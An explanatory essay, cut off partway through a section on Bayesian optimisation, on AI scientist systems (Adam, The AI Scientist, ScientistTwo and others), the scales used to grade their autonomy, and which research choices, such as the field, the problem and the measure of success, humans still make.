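# Which parts of science AI scientists still leave to humans

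## What an AI scientist is and how its autonomy is graded

An AI scientist is a computer system that proposes hypotheses, tests them by experiment, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses accordingly, all as one connected process. Work on automating parts of science goes back to the 1960s and DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer data. Today's systems combine large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text and code) with databases, statistical methods and laboratory robots. People still shape nearly all of the research these systems do, mostly by making decisions before the system starts.

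Ross King, whose group built the first robot scientist, lists those decisions in his August survey, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026). He claims that no existing system matches the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. People usually choose the domain and largely fix the instruments, the materials, the hypothesis language (the vocabulary and grammar in which a system can state hypotheses), the objective function (the quantity the system has to maximise or minimise) and the actions it may take. Systems rarely invent new experimental technologies, rebuild the concepts of their field or decide which problems matter.

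King hedges every part of this with "usually", "largely" or "rarely", so one counterexample doesn't refute it. His support is a table of representative systems with the main limitation of each, which amounts to an expert's judgement of a sample he picked himself. He holds that machines can already automate the individual components of science and that the remaining problem is integration. But integration alone would not remove the limits on his list, because a system can join every stage smoothly and still work on a question and with instruments that somebody else provided. King partly concedes this in his roadmap, where he writes that higher autonomy takes more than longer workflows. Systems would have to change how they represent a problem, invent experimental actions and recognise when an instrument isn't good enough.

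### Assistants, agents, self-driving laboratories and AI scientists

King separates four types of system. An AI scientific assistant supports one or more research activities, such as literature search or data analysis, under close human direction. An agentic system is a language model that plans and carries out many steps with tools such as search, code and databases. It can take a computational project from idea to written report, without physical experiments. A self-driving laboratory runs physical experiments with automated equipment, and its software picks each next experiment from earlier results within a fixed experimental domain. It is usually used for optimisation, and may find the best recipe for a catalyst without ever stating a hypothesis about why the recipe works. An AI scientist, in King's sense, combines hypothesis generation, experiment, interpretation and revision of beliefs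 in one process, with a stated degree of autonomy.

Other researchers use the term far more loosely. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides research into literature review, idea generation, experimental preparation, experimental execution, scientific writing and paper generation. Its catalogue of AI-scientist works includes benchmarks and tools that cover only one or two stages, and its endpoint for research is a publication-ready manuscript. The survey treats The AI Scientist, a program that writes machine-learning papers, as the defining achievement of 2024, while King classifies the same program as an agentic system.

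The disagreement is about what research produces. If the product is a paper, a program can qualify as an AI scientist without revising a belief. King's stricter definition is more useful for finding out which decisions the program makes and which humans make, because a revised belief, unlike a finished manuscript, has to feed into the next choice of experiment.

### From a question to a revised belief

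King describes research as a loop in which existing knowledge leads to a question, the question leads to hypotheses, each hypothesis has consequences that an experiment could show, and the observations change the existing knowledge. He argues that a break anywhere in the loop makes the system a tool again. The links can also fail without an obvious sign. Software can translate a sound experimental design into the wrong instrument instructions, and a statistical analysis can be mathematically correct but answer the wrong question.

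Revising beliefs has a standard mathematical form. King wants an AI scientist to attach a probability to each hypothesis and to change it by Bayes' theorem. For two rival hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and an observation $E$, the theorem gives

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the Bayes factor, which measures how much better $H_1$ predicted the observation than $H_2$ did. If the two hypotheses start at even odds, and the observation had a probability of 0.8 under $H_1$ and 0.2 under $H_2$, the odds become four to one in favor of $H_1$. An observation that both hypotheses predicted equally well leaves the odds unchanged.

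An experiment is therefore worth running to the extent that the rivals disagree about how it will come out. Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design for uncovering biological networks*, describe a scoring rule built on this idea. Take a set $M$ of candidate models, and let $l_x$ be the number of them that predict outcome $x$ for experiment $e$. The score of the experiment is

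$$H_e = -\sum_x \frac{l_x}{|M|}\log_2\frac{l_x}{|M|}$$

If all eight candidates predict the same outcome, the score is zero and the experiment would waste money. If four predict one outcome and four predict another, the score is one bit. If all eight predict different outcomes, the score is three bits, and a single clean result rules out all but one.

A system that applies this rule does choose its own experiments. But the formula takes $M$ and the list of possible experiments as given, and no value of $H_e$ can indicate that every candidate in $M$ is wrong. King thinks scientific discovery is generally "M-open", a statisticians' term for situations in which all the available models may be false, and he wants separate checks on whether even the best candidate fits the data.

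### Adam

King's group commissioned Adam at the end of 2005. It was an automated laboratory about the size of an office cubicle, with a freezer, incubators, liquid-handling robots, robot arms and a computer that did the reasoning.

It had a semi-automated forerunner, which the group described in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004). That machine worked out the functions of genes that yeast uses to make aromatic amino acids. Biologists already knew the answers, so the study tested the machine's method of choosing experiments. The method cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and it was competitive with human performance.

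Adam went on to a question that was still open. Yeast contains some enzymes (proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions) whose genes nobody had identified. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, call these "locally orphan enzymes", and Adam's task was to find their genes. It stated each hypothesis in logic, as a fixed relation with two blanks to fill:

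`encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25')`

In English, the statement is that the yeast gene YBR166C encodes the enzyme numbered 1.1.1.25. Adam used such a statement and a model of yeast metabolism to deduce a prediction that a robot can check: adding a certain compound to the growth medium should change how a yeast strain without that gene grows.

The *Supporting Online Material* to the group's 2009 paper sets out how Adam filled the blanks:

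1. It searched its metabolic model for reactions with no known gene.
2. It computed which of these reactions yeast needs for growth, in the sense that removing one leaves no path from the starting nutrients to the end products.
3. It looked up the class of enzyme that drives the reaction.
4. It found genes for that class in other organisms.
5. It searched the yeast genome for similar sequences.
6. It proposed the closest matches as the missing genes.

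The database held one gene for the enzyme 2-aminoadipate transaminase, from the brown rat. Three yeast genes resembled it, so Adam proposed all three as candidates.

In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, King wrote that his group's goal was to find the series of experiments that minimised the expected cost of eliminating all hypotheses but one. Each hypothesis had a probability, and each experiment's cost was the price of its chemicals. Computing the best series exactly is very hard, so Adam approximated it. The choice was narrower for the orphan enzymes. Adam identified the metabolites (small molecules that take part in the cell's chemistry) within two reactions of the enzyme and compared them with its list of available ones, which left three for the transaminase.

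It then grew normal yeast and the strain without the gene, each with and without the metabolite, with 24 repeats of each combination. It measured only how much light passed through the cultures. Software turned the readings into growth curves, and a machine-learning classifier tested whether the two strains responded differently.

King's group published the results in 2009 as *The Automation of Science*. Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve of the hypotheses were new, and the experiments supported them. Six others already had good evidence in the literature (King counts seven in his magazine article), which served as a check on the method. The group verified three conclusions with manual experiments. Two years after publication, King wrote that as far as he knew, nobody outside his group had tried to reproduce the results.

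Adam's conclusion that the gene BCY1 encodes a glutaminase was probably wrong, even though all 11 metabolites that were expected to affect the growth of the strain without the gene did so. Biologists had good evidence that BCY1 encodes part of a kinase, a protein that helps control other enzymes, and the loss of that control may by itself explain the growth differences. Adam could not consider this explanation because its builders had given it a model of metabolism with no control mechanisms, and so no way to state it.

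King's list of human-made choices fits Adam closely. The builders chose yeast metabolism as the domain and had Adam study orphan enzymes because new knowledge seemed most likely there. They supplied the instruments, the metabolites, and a library of strains each missing one gene. They also defined the relations Adam could use to state a hypothesis, and they set the objective. The University of Cambridge reported that two of its researchers helped build the metabolic model and designed the basic experimental format, including the media and growth conditions. Adam selected which gene to propose for which enzyme and which strain and metabolite to use in the test, then assessed whether the result supported the proposal.

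Some people deny that this was discovery. Their objection goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could only do what people knew how to order it to do. King replies with an analogy from Alan Turing: teachers don't get all the credit for what their pupils discover. The analogy is better support for giving Adam credit than for saying it controlled the research. Adam's builders didn't know which genes would turn up, so the findings weren't already theirs, but they had decided in advance what form a finding could take.

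### King's six levels and Takahashi's seven

King grades autonomy by how much people intervene in the research.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations or searches that someone requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data or optimising a given function | Define the task, provide the inputs and interpret the result |
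| 2: workflow autonomy | Joins several tasks; may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and step in repeatedly to select, pass on information or approve |
| 3: closed-loop autonomy | Chooses and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates a model, within a predefined question and experimental space | Specify the objective, the available actions and the operating limits |
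| 4: research-programme autonomy | Formulates subsidiary questions, generates and tests hypotheses and communicates conclusions, within a broad domain | Choose the domain; set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems, creates concepts and experimental methods, runs long programmes | Nothing inside the discovery process |

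The human role at level 3 covers most of King's list, so his claim about present systems roughly means that they have reached level 3 but seldom gone beyond it. Adam is also at level 3, even though it generated hypotheses, which seems like level 4, because all its hypotheses answered the same predefined question in the same form.

A level number means little without the name of its scale. An earlier essay, the OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science*, also uses a scale from 0 to 5. It puts robot scientists at level four because they close the loop and need people only to supply the initial information and the consumables. The boundaries between its levels are also unclear. The essay suggests that theorem provers may belong to level three, then uses one to illustrate level four.

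In *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation*, Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, classifies machines by what people still have to supply. He modeled his scale on the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars. A car at the highest level does all the driving, but the passenger still chooses the destination. Takahashi's scale has a further level, at which the machine also chooses the goal of the research.

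| Level | What the machine does | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculates | The program |
| 1 | Searches a closed system, as in Go or theorem proving | The search space and the scoring function |
| 2 | Searches an open system, where only an experiment reveals the score | The search range and the scoring function |
| 3 | Generates and tests hypotheses in a fixed form | The form of the model, the way to generate a first model, and the measure of information gained |
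| 4 | Generates hypotheses in any form, which may call for new instruments | The object of study and the measure of information gained |
| 5 | Plans the research and devises the measure | The purpose of the research |
| 6 | Sets the purpose | Nothing |

King's level 3 spans Takahashi's levels 2 and 3. It includes both a laboratory that tunes a recipe and a robot that tests explanations, since both run closed loops inside a space that people defined. Takahashi separates them because the robot also needs a form for its hypotheses. At Takahashi's higher levels, the system takes over the choices that King describes as human-made, one at a time: the hypothesis language at level 4, the measure of success at level 5 and the problem itself at level 6. Takahashi's scale is therefore better for identifying which decisions people still make, and King's for judging how often they have to step in.

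Takahashi places a yeast system that King and colleagues published in 2019 at level 3, just below The AI Scientist. Software built a starting model from databases and compared its predictions with measured growth, and a robot then knocked out the gene about which the model was least certain. This was a full loop that included hypotheses, but the programmers had fixed the mathematical form of the model, the robot could only delete genes from a chosen set, and the instruments measured only growth rates and the amounts of a few metabolites. Takahashi puts The AI Scientist at level 4 within its narrow field because it writes its ideas in ordinary language.

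Takahashi admits that the number and order of his middle levels are partly arbitrary. The order could fail, because a program might choose its own topics while still limited to a hypothesis language that someone else wrote. Neither scale has a level for that combination.

### Major discoveries at level 3 and trivia at level 5

King asks researchers to report autonomy separately from capability (how well a system performs), generality (the range of domains it can handle), scientific significance (how important its discoveries are), scale, reliability and risk. He points out that a level 3 machine might discover something of great importance, while a level 5 machine might produce results that are trivial or wrong.

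The claim about level 3 is easy to accept. Takahashi describes a RIKEN project in which an optimisation program and a humanoid laboratory robot looked for the best conditions for turning stem cells into retinal pigment cells. People had specified the goal and the permitted moves. The robot tested about 150 of roughly 300 million combinations and finished in months a job that had taken skilled specialists years. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, runs no experiments and fits King's level 1, yet its database offers structures for more than 200 million proteins.

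Trivial findings at level 5 are a more awkward case. Takahashi imagines an artificial cell with engineered gene circuits that can process simple symbols. By trial and error, the cell builds a symbolic representation of its surroundings and finds the responses it needs to survive. He argues that, in a broad sense, such a cell reaches level 6, the top of his scale, even though its reasoning may be far below a human's.

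A machine that works without help but picks only trivial questions doesn't clearly qualify for level 5 on King's scale. It meets the part of the definition about human intervention but fails the part that says the system can identify *important* problems. The top level therefore depends partly on capability, which the scale was meant to exclude. King could reply that an ability need not show in every result, and that good scientists waste time on trivia too. That would save the definition, but somebody would still have to judge whether the machine has the ability, which is a judgement about capability.

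The ambiguity carries over to the claim of August 2026, which combines breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy in a single phrase. Anyone can produce crude autonomy by telling a language model to pick its own research topic and then not intervening. The interesting part of King's claim is that no such machine would choose as well as a first-rate scientist. Testing that requires evidence about how good the machine's decisions are when people let it make them, which a record of who made each decision doesn't provide.

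### Inability, cost and refusal

A level also doesn't show why people kept a choice for themselves. The system may be unable to make the choice, or handing it over may cost too much. People may also keep a choice that the system could handle. King notes that they may closely supervise even a highly capable system for reasons of safety or law.

Adam made its mistake about BCY1 because it could not form hypotheses about regulation. Its procedure only paired a gene with an enzyme, so more yeast and more computing time would not have helped. It would have needed predicate invention, the addition of a concept or relation that its original language lacked.

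Adam's 2004 forerunner generated hypotheses by purely logical inference. That method became too inefficient when the group moved from one pathway to the whole of yeast metabolism, so for Adam they replaced it with a search for genes that resemble known ones. They narrowed the search to save computing time, and a faster machine or a better algorithm might have made that unnecessary.

Takahashi's example of refusal is MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to plan antibiotic treatment for blood infections. He reports that 65% of its diagnoses were correct, which was better than doctors who did not specialise in bacterial infections but worse than specialists, who managed 80%. Hospitals never adopted it, and Takahashi attributes this to liability, since a program could not be held responsible for a wrong diagnosis. The specialists' higher accuracy gave hospitals another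 reason to hesitate, and Takahashi himself questions how well a closed set of rules can handle the complexity of real patients.

A task may stay with humans because AI can't do it, because automating it costs too much, or because people refuse to hand it over. A new method would remove the first reason, cheaper computing or robots the second, and a change in the law or a record of safe use the third. King points out that a false sentence from a language model is undesirable, whereas a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard. From outside, the three reasons can look the same. A laboratory may require a person to approve every command because its staff distrust the model's judgement, because automatic checks are too expensive to build, or because they are following a rule. King's scale would put the laboratory at level 2 in each case.

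## Who chooses the field and the research problem

A scientist chooses a field, such as yeast metabolism, then a problem in it, such as finding the genes for yeast's orphan enzymes, and then sub-questions small enough for an experiment to answer, such as whether a particular gene encodes a particular enzyme. King's group chose the field and the problem for Adam, which chose only the sub-questions.

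Newer systems vary in how much they choose. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), people gave a research goal to Google's Co-Scientist, which generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses. They gave ScientistTwo, a Google system for machine-learning research, problems from published papers, along with the datasets and metrics for measuring success. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of The AI Scientist name only a subfield of machine learning. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave agents just a sentence or two about the kind of research to do.

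| System | Field | Problem | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | People | People | System |
| ScientistTwo | People | People | System |
| The AI Scientist | People | System | System |
| Fujimura's agents | People set a broad area, and the agent picks a field within it | System | System |

No system in the table chooses its field without human direction. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, includes open-ended research as a level on its autonomy scale but treats that level as aspirational and places no system there.

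Developers can choose the research problem before a run begins and still truthfully report that nobody intervened during the run. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore treats who chooses the scientific objective and who chooses the next experiment as separate questions, and warns that reporting only unattended operating time can conceal human work.

### Solving problems and creating them

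Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Science*, argue that nearly all of AI's scientific successes are solutions to what they call the easy problem. A scientist specifies an input, an output and a way to score the output, then collects examples and runs an optimisation program. For AlphaFold 2, the input was a protein's amino-acid sequence, the output was its three-dimensional structure, and the score depended on how far each part lay from its true position. The engineering may be very difficult, but the problem is "easy" in the sense that everyone knows from the start what to optimise, whereas the hard problem is coming up with the specification.

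Battleday and Gershman argue mainly against Herbert Simon, who worked with Pat Langley and others on programs that reconstructed famous discoveries. Simon thought that scientific thinking was ordinary problem solving applied to unusual problems, and that discovery therefore had a logic. They reply that he explained how to search through hypotheses once somebody has supplied the problem and the basic concepts, but not how a scientist arrives at the problem.

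One example is STAHLp, a program from 1986 that "discovered" the role of oxygen. Its programmers gave it two beliefs from eighteenth-century chemistry: that mercury consists of its calx (mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a supposed inflammable substance, and that heating the calx yields mercury and a colourless gas. Combining these beliefs produces a contradiction, which STAHLp repaired by adding the gas to one side of a reaction. But most continental chemists of the time didn't think air took part in chemical combinations. Antoine Lavoisier had to widen chemistry to include air before anyone could pose the puzzle that STAHLp solved. The programmers also picked these two helpful beliefs out of many inconsistent ones.

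AlphaFold 2 is a modern success that shows the same division of labour. The original protein-folding problem was to explain the physical process by which a chain of amino acids takes its shape. AlphaFold 2's designers instead set out to predict only the final shape, which let them use a huge supply of sequence data that contained little information about folding. People made this change of problem, which Battleday and Gershman consider part of the project's genius.

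They divide the hard problem into two tasks: deciding which phenomena a theory has to explain (domain specification) and deciding which constraints it has to satisfy (constraint specification). Scientists go back and forth between these tasks and the search for a theory, because they often find out halfway through that they are solving the wrong problem. In everyday research too, a first-year graduate student isn't given a catalogue of optimisation problems and has to work out what is worth doing.

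Choosing a problem could be treated as a search in which one lists many candidate questions, scores them and takes the best. Battleday and Gershman's argument allows for this, but the difficulty then lies in the scoring, because something has to determine which patterns are interesting or useful. They think that a scientist's taste, which a good advisor passes on to students, determines much of this. They don't show that a machine couldn't acquire such taste. They even called The AI Scientist "arguably the first artificial scientist that addresses the hard problem", though they found that its ideas were mostly small additions and recombinations.

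According to King, a useful scientific question should concern something that is still uncertain and that can be answered by observation, experiment or proof. It should connect to existing knowledge, have consequences for other beliefs or for applications, be specific enough to guide the work, and be important enough to justify its cost. He suggests that a system could find such questions where publications contradict each other or where theories predict measurements badly, or by working backwards from a goal such as curing a disease.

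A program can check much of this list by searching the literature and trying out a method, though importance is harder to check. King thinks a system can estimate how much an answer would reduce uncertainty or open up new experiments, but he leaves it to people to rank human needs.

### The AI Scientist

The user of The AI Scientist names a subfield, and the system builds an archive of ideas within it. For each idea, the system writes a title, an explanation of why the idea is interesting and an experimental plan. It discards ideas that are too similar to published work, then writes and runs code, drafts a paper and reviews the draft.

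In the system's template-based mode, people also supply a working program, for example one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The system proposes changes to this program, scores its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, and runs up to five experiments in order. King complains that the system's insights are largely incremental and tightly bounded by the initial code. That is a fair description of this mode, because every idea starts as a variation on the supplied program.

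The template-free mode removes that restriction. The system first writes a proposal with a problem, a method and an expected result, then writes its own starting code. Its experiments have four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning it, carrying out the main research plan, and running ablation studies, which remove components to find out what each contributes. At each stage it explores several versions in parallel, and a language model picks the most promising one to develop. The system can search a public repository for datasets, and its prompt gives ten examples to start from.

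Yamada and colleagues tested the template-free mode at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was about the limitations of deep learning, and the researchers gave the system this theme as its prompt. They picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage and chose three papers to submit. They checked that the idea fitted the workshop, that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and that the formatting was right, but they didn't change the papers.

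The three submissions went into a pool of 43 papers. Reviewers knew that some were AI-generated but not which. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the researchers had not withdrawn it, as they had planned to do with any AI-generated paper. The other two fell short of the threshold. In their own review, the researchers also judged one paper good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

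The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. If three ordinary papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, one or none would be accepted about 22% of the time, so one acceptance in three doesn't show whether The AI Scientist is better or worse than a typical author. The result does show that a system can turn a broad theme into a specific question that reviewers will take seriously.

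The filtering weakens the evidence about problem selection. Yamada and colleagues point out that without it the same papers would still have existed, along with others, at a greater total cost. This is a good defence of the claim that the system wrote the papers. But a scientist with the same ideas would also have had to decide which to pursue, and people made part of that decision here. The acceptance therefore doesn't show how good the system's own choices would have been.

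### ScientistTwo

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an explicit division of labour in which a human defines the scientific challenge and the system does everything else. The system identifies the weaknesses of the best existing method, proposes fixes and ranks them by novelty. It tests the most novel fixes on a small part of the benchmark, then tests those that work on the full benchmark. After ablation studies, it writes a paper. AI reviewers criticise the paper, and the system runs further experiments to answer them.

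The researchers tested ScientistTwo on problems from 107 papers from top machine-learning conferences. It improved on the published methods for 86 of them, by an average of 25.2%, and an AI reviewer gave its papers higher scores than the average accepted paper at two of those conferences.

These results are impressive, but working on a problem that humans have already chosen is the easy part. Human reviewers had judged each of the 107 problems worth publishing on, and human authors had turned it into datasets and a score. ScientistTwo does choose a sub-question when it selects which weakness to address, but its success rate doesn't show whether it could have found the 107 problems. Nam and colleagues call the system "fully autonomous", which is true only of the work done after the problem is chosen.

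### Agents that formulate their own question

Fujimura noticed that people had decided both where The AI Scientist looked and which of its outputs the world saw. The new experiment let people set only the area, in a sentence or two, and counted every run after development ended. The instructions pointed towards societal problems that open data could help to study, without naming a field or a topic. A general-purpose coding agent running the model gpt-6.1-sol then followed a written procedure:

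1. Write down the first three questions that come to mind and mark them as obvious.
2. List at least six computing technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, and look outside computer science for people who could use them to make a judgement that they couldn't make before.
3. Write at least twelve questions and check each for known faults, such as an answer that follows from definitions or that no public data can confirm.
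4. Score the candidates on seven scales and send the top five to another model for criticism.
5. Choose the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

All five runs produced a finished paper, and nobody gave the agents research advice. The agents took 33 to 72 minutes to choose a topic. One studied whether satellite data could help detect one-year changes in tree cover, and another studied how to sample farmland to estimate changes in the diversity of Swiss crops. Two of the five main results were negative or null.

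People had still fixed a lot besides the area. Fujimura had written the procedure, listed types of study to avoid and chosen the scales the agent used to score questions, so the agent didn't decide what made a question good. It had twelve hours for a first draft, a laptop for its computations and $20 to spend on the critic.

The thirteen development runs suggest how much the human-written sentence influenced the choice of topic. When the instructions set the field to computer science, the agents chose topics such as caches and document retrieval. In one of these runs, 7 of 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or deduplication, apparently because the agent took its ideas from the limits of its own working environment. After Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence about societal problems, 14 of 15 candidate questions were about such problems. Other instructions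 and sometimes the model also changed between runs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the sentence.

The first run had no assigned field or selection procedure, which makes it the closest of all to King's level 5. The agent thought of two candidate problems, chose an exact calculation for a variant of the birthday problem (how likely it is that people in a group share a birthday), and stopped after about 12 minutes of its three hours. A single early run can't establish what agents do when left alone, but this one shows that an agent free to choose its own problem can still choose an unambitious one.

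Fujimura relied entirely on AI models to judge the papers. Claude Opus 5.5 re-ran each study from its records and reproduced the numbers, and the research agent then revised its draft. Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, read only the final papers and reviewed each twice. On a scale from 1 to 10, Gemini's scores averaged 5.4 and Muse's averaged 4.1. Gemini rated all five papers workshop level, while seven of Muse's ten reviews were undecided. Neither model clearly rated any paper good enough for the main track of a top venue.

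Both reviewers gave higher marks for correctness than for novelty or generality. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they found the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. If they are right, the agents did poorly on King's requirement that a question concern something still uncertain, even though their procedure scored candidate questions for unpredictability. Nobody has yet checked these ratings against human judgement, though a human evaluation is planned. Fujimura also counted the pilot run after seeing three later results, and discloses this as a deviation from the plan. Fujimura concludes that the system is weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters and isn't already settled by the study's design.

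### Research taste

Research taste is judgement about which questions, results and directions will prove important. Many automated research loops replace it with a rule that keeps a change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes one such loop and concludes that the rule imposes greedy hill-climbing, which affects the agent's later hypotheses, so the agent keeps refining the current best design.

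In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the research taste that AI scientists lack. They built kkanbu, a model of one researcher's preferences, as a network of that person's stances, values and ways of reasoning. In their research loop, AI agents trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of obstacles. At four points in each experiment, the agents could consult kkanbu on what to read, what to try, how to analyse the result or what to investigate next. The researchers ran the same loop with and without kkanbu on eleven lines of research.

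They also made every experiment record its prediction, and the result that would refute it, before training began. This seems to have been enough to prevent the drift. The loop refuted 20 of its 27 completed hypotheses with kkanbu and 19 of 27 without it. Once, the loop without kkanbu recorded an improvement of 2.6 points as a failure because it had set a target of 3.

Taste didn't produce better scores. The main measure was a weighted success rate out of 100, with more weight on crowded rooms. The best newly trained controller scored 90.96 and came from the loop without kkanbu. After two refuted hypotheses, that loop had found that the expert demonstrations never included a sidestep, so it generated new ones that did. The loop with kkanbu reached 92.43 by adding a filter to a controller it had already trained. The researchers report this result separately because it involved no new training.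 They also caution that they picked the best of five filter settings on the same test, which may inflate the score.

Adding kkanbu changed the direction of the research. Only the loop with kkanbu tried to improve controllers after training, in five experiments. It also carried lessons from one line of research to another, while the other loop repeated the same diagnosis of the demonstrations in about seven lines before acting on it. But the researcher's profile already named adaptation after training as one of four directions to explore, so the extra breadth was partly a human choice that kkanbu passed on.

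The comparison is also weakened because a different researcher operated each loop, so differences in their skill could explain some of the results. The shared instructions and scoring already contained much of the same person's taste, which probably made kkanbu look less useful than it would in a loop without them. People had also chosen the robot, its sensors, the training conditions and the test, so kkanbu could only influence sub-questions. The experiment shows that a copy of somebody's taste can steer a loop. It wasn't designed to test whether a system can develop good taste of its own, and a navigation score couldn't measure whether the new directions were important.

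### Can models tell which research will matter?

The available tests mostly measure something easier to judge than importance. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer, for example, predicts whether a conference will accept a paper. Yamada and colleagues report its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected ones. Guessing would score 50%. The reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which its underlying model couldn't have seen in training. In a 2021 experiment at another conference, two human committees judged the same papers, and their agreement was 66% on the same measure.

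The Automated Reviewer's totals match those of the human committees, but it makes different errors. It approved 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committees. The humans were far more likely than the Automated Reviewer to reject a paper that the other committee had accepted. A system that used this reviewer to choose its own research would let through about half of what a conference would reject. Acceptance is also a weak sign of importance, since two groups of experts disagree about it so often.

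Tests of research ideas have had a similar problem. Fujimura cites a study with more than 100 language-processing researchers, in which language models' ideas scored higher than experts' ideas for novelty and slightly lower for feasibility. When researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared. Apparently, an idea can look promising on paper for reasons that have little to do with how well it works in practice, and a system that selects its own ideas by reading them could make the same mistake.

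Zhang and colleagues found that kkanbu's numerical predictions were routinely wrong even when its designs won, and that its hypotheses held up no more often than the other loop's. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Human experts objected to the substance of the research because in one case it was unclear why the subject mattered, and in the other the agent had generalised too far from limited experiments.

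None of this proves that models can't recognise important research. Human scientists are poor at it too, so a fair test would compare their forecasts with a model's on work whose influence later became clear. But the evidence so far supports King, since these systems are much better at carrying out a project than at showing that it was worth doing.

### The pull of measurable problems

One criticism of AI in science is that it draws scientists towards problems with plenty of data and a clear way to score results, because it works best on those. This resembles the McNamara fallacy, the mistake of judging only by what one can measure. The fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War, whom critics accused of treating counts of enemy dead as a measure of progress.

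Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, looked for such effects in 41.3 million natural science papers, using a language model to identify those whose authors had used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics overall and 22% less engagement between scientists. The researchers conclude that AI-assisted work is concentrated in the areas with the most data and tends to automate established fields instead of opening new ones.

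These are correlations. Scientists in data-rich fields may have been the first to find AI useful, and ambitious or well-funded ones may adopt new tools sooner. The narrowing is also small compared with the career advantages, though even a small one would matter if it reduced work on the neglected questions from which new fields grow.

The study is at best indirect evidence about autonomous systems. It concerns people who chose their own problems, used AI as a tool and had careers to think about. An AI scientist has no career, although its developers do. The mechanism still applies, because a system like ScientistTwo can't begin without a benchmark, and any agent that has to finish within hours on a laptop will favour questions that already have data.

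Fujimura's runs fit this expectation. Four of the five chosen studies used public summaries of satellite images, and all five runs had listed one such dataset, AlphaEarth, among their technologies. One agent dropped its second-highest-scoring question, about whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, because it couldn't get access to the software. But some of this convergence came from the instructions, which required public data and a public way of checking the answer. An agent with a laboratory or a fieldwork budget might choose differently, and if it made data cheap to collect, it could even draw research towards questions that people had neglected for lack of data.

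Autonomous systems could also narrow research because copies of one model may propose the same questions, an effect that Hao and colleagues had no reason to measure. Human scientists who move towards the same data still bring different training and interests with them. In two consecutive development runs with the same model and nearly the same instructions for choosing a topic, Fujimura counted seven pairs of matching candidate questions, although neither run had access to the other.

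## Who decides what counts as success

Choosing a research problem doesn't settle what would count as solving it. For an automated system, the definition of success is usually an objective function, a quantity to maximise or minimise. This is different from the problem, the constraints and the values behind the research, though it is easily confused with them. Suppose a team wants to replace the flammable liquid electrolyte in a battery (the material that carries ions between the electrodes) with a solid. The problem is to find a solid that works. The objective function might be how well the solid conducts ions at room temperature. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable answer has to meet, such as containing no lead, and a material that breaks it is rejected however well it conducts ions. A value is a reason for caring about the result, such as the belief that safe batteries matter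 more than cheap ones.

The software receives only the objective function and the constraints, so it can optimize the objective, meet every constraint, and still leave the problem unsolved. For example, it might find an excellent conductor that cracks after a week of use.

### How a self-driving laboratory pursues an objective

Suppose a self-driving laboratory has to maximise the yield of a chemical reaction by varying the temperature and the amount of catalyst. According to King, such laboratories most often choose their experiments by Bayesian optimisation, a method for cases in which each measurement is expensive. It works as follows:

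1. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every untested combination $x$, the model gives a predicted yield $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which expresses how uncertain the prediction is.
2. A scoring rule, known as an acquisition function, turns these two numbers into a single score.
3. The robot runs the experiment with the highest score, and an instrument measures the yield.
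4. The software adds the result to its data, refits the model and scores the remaining candidates again.

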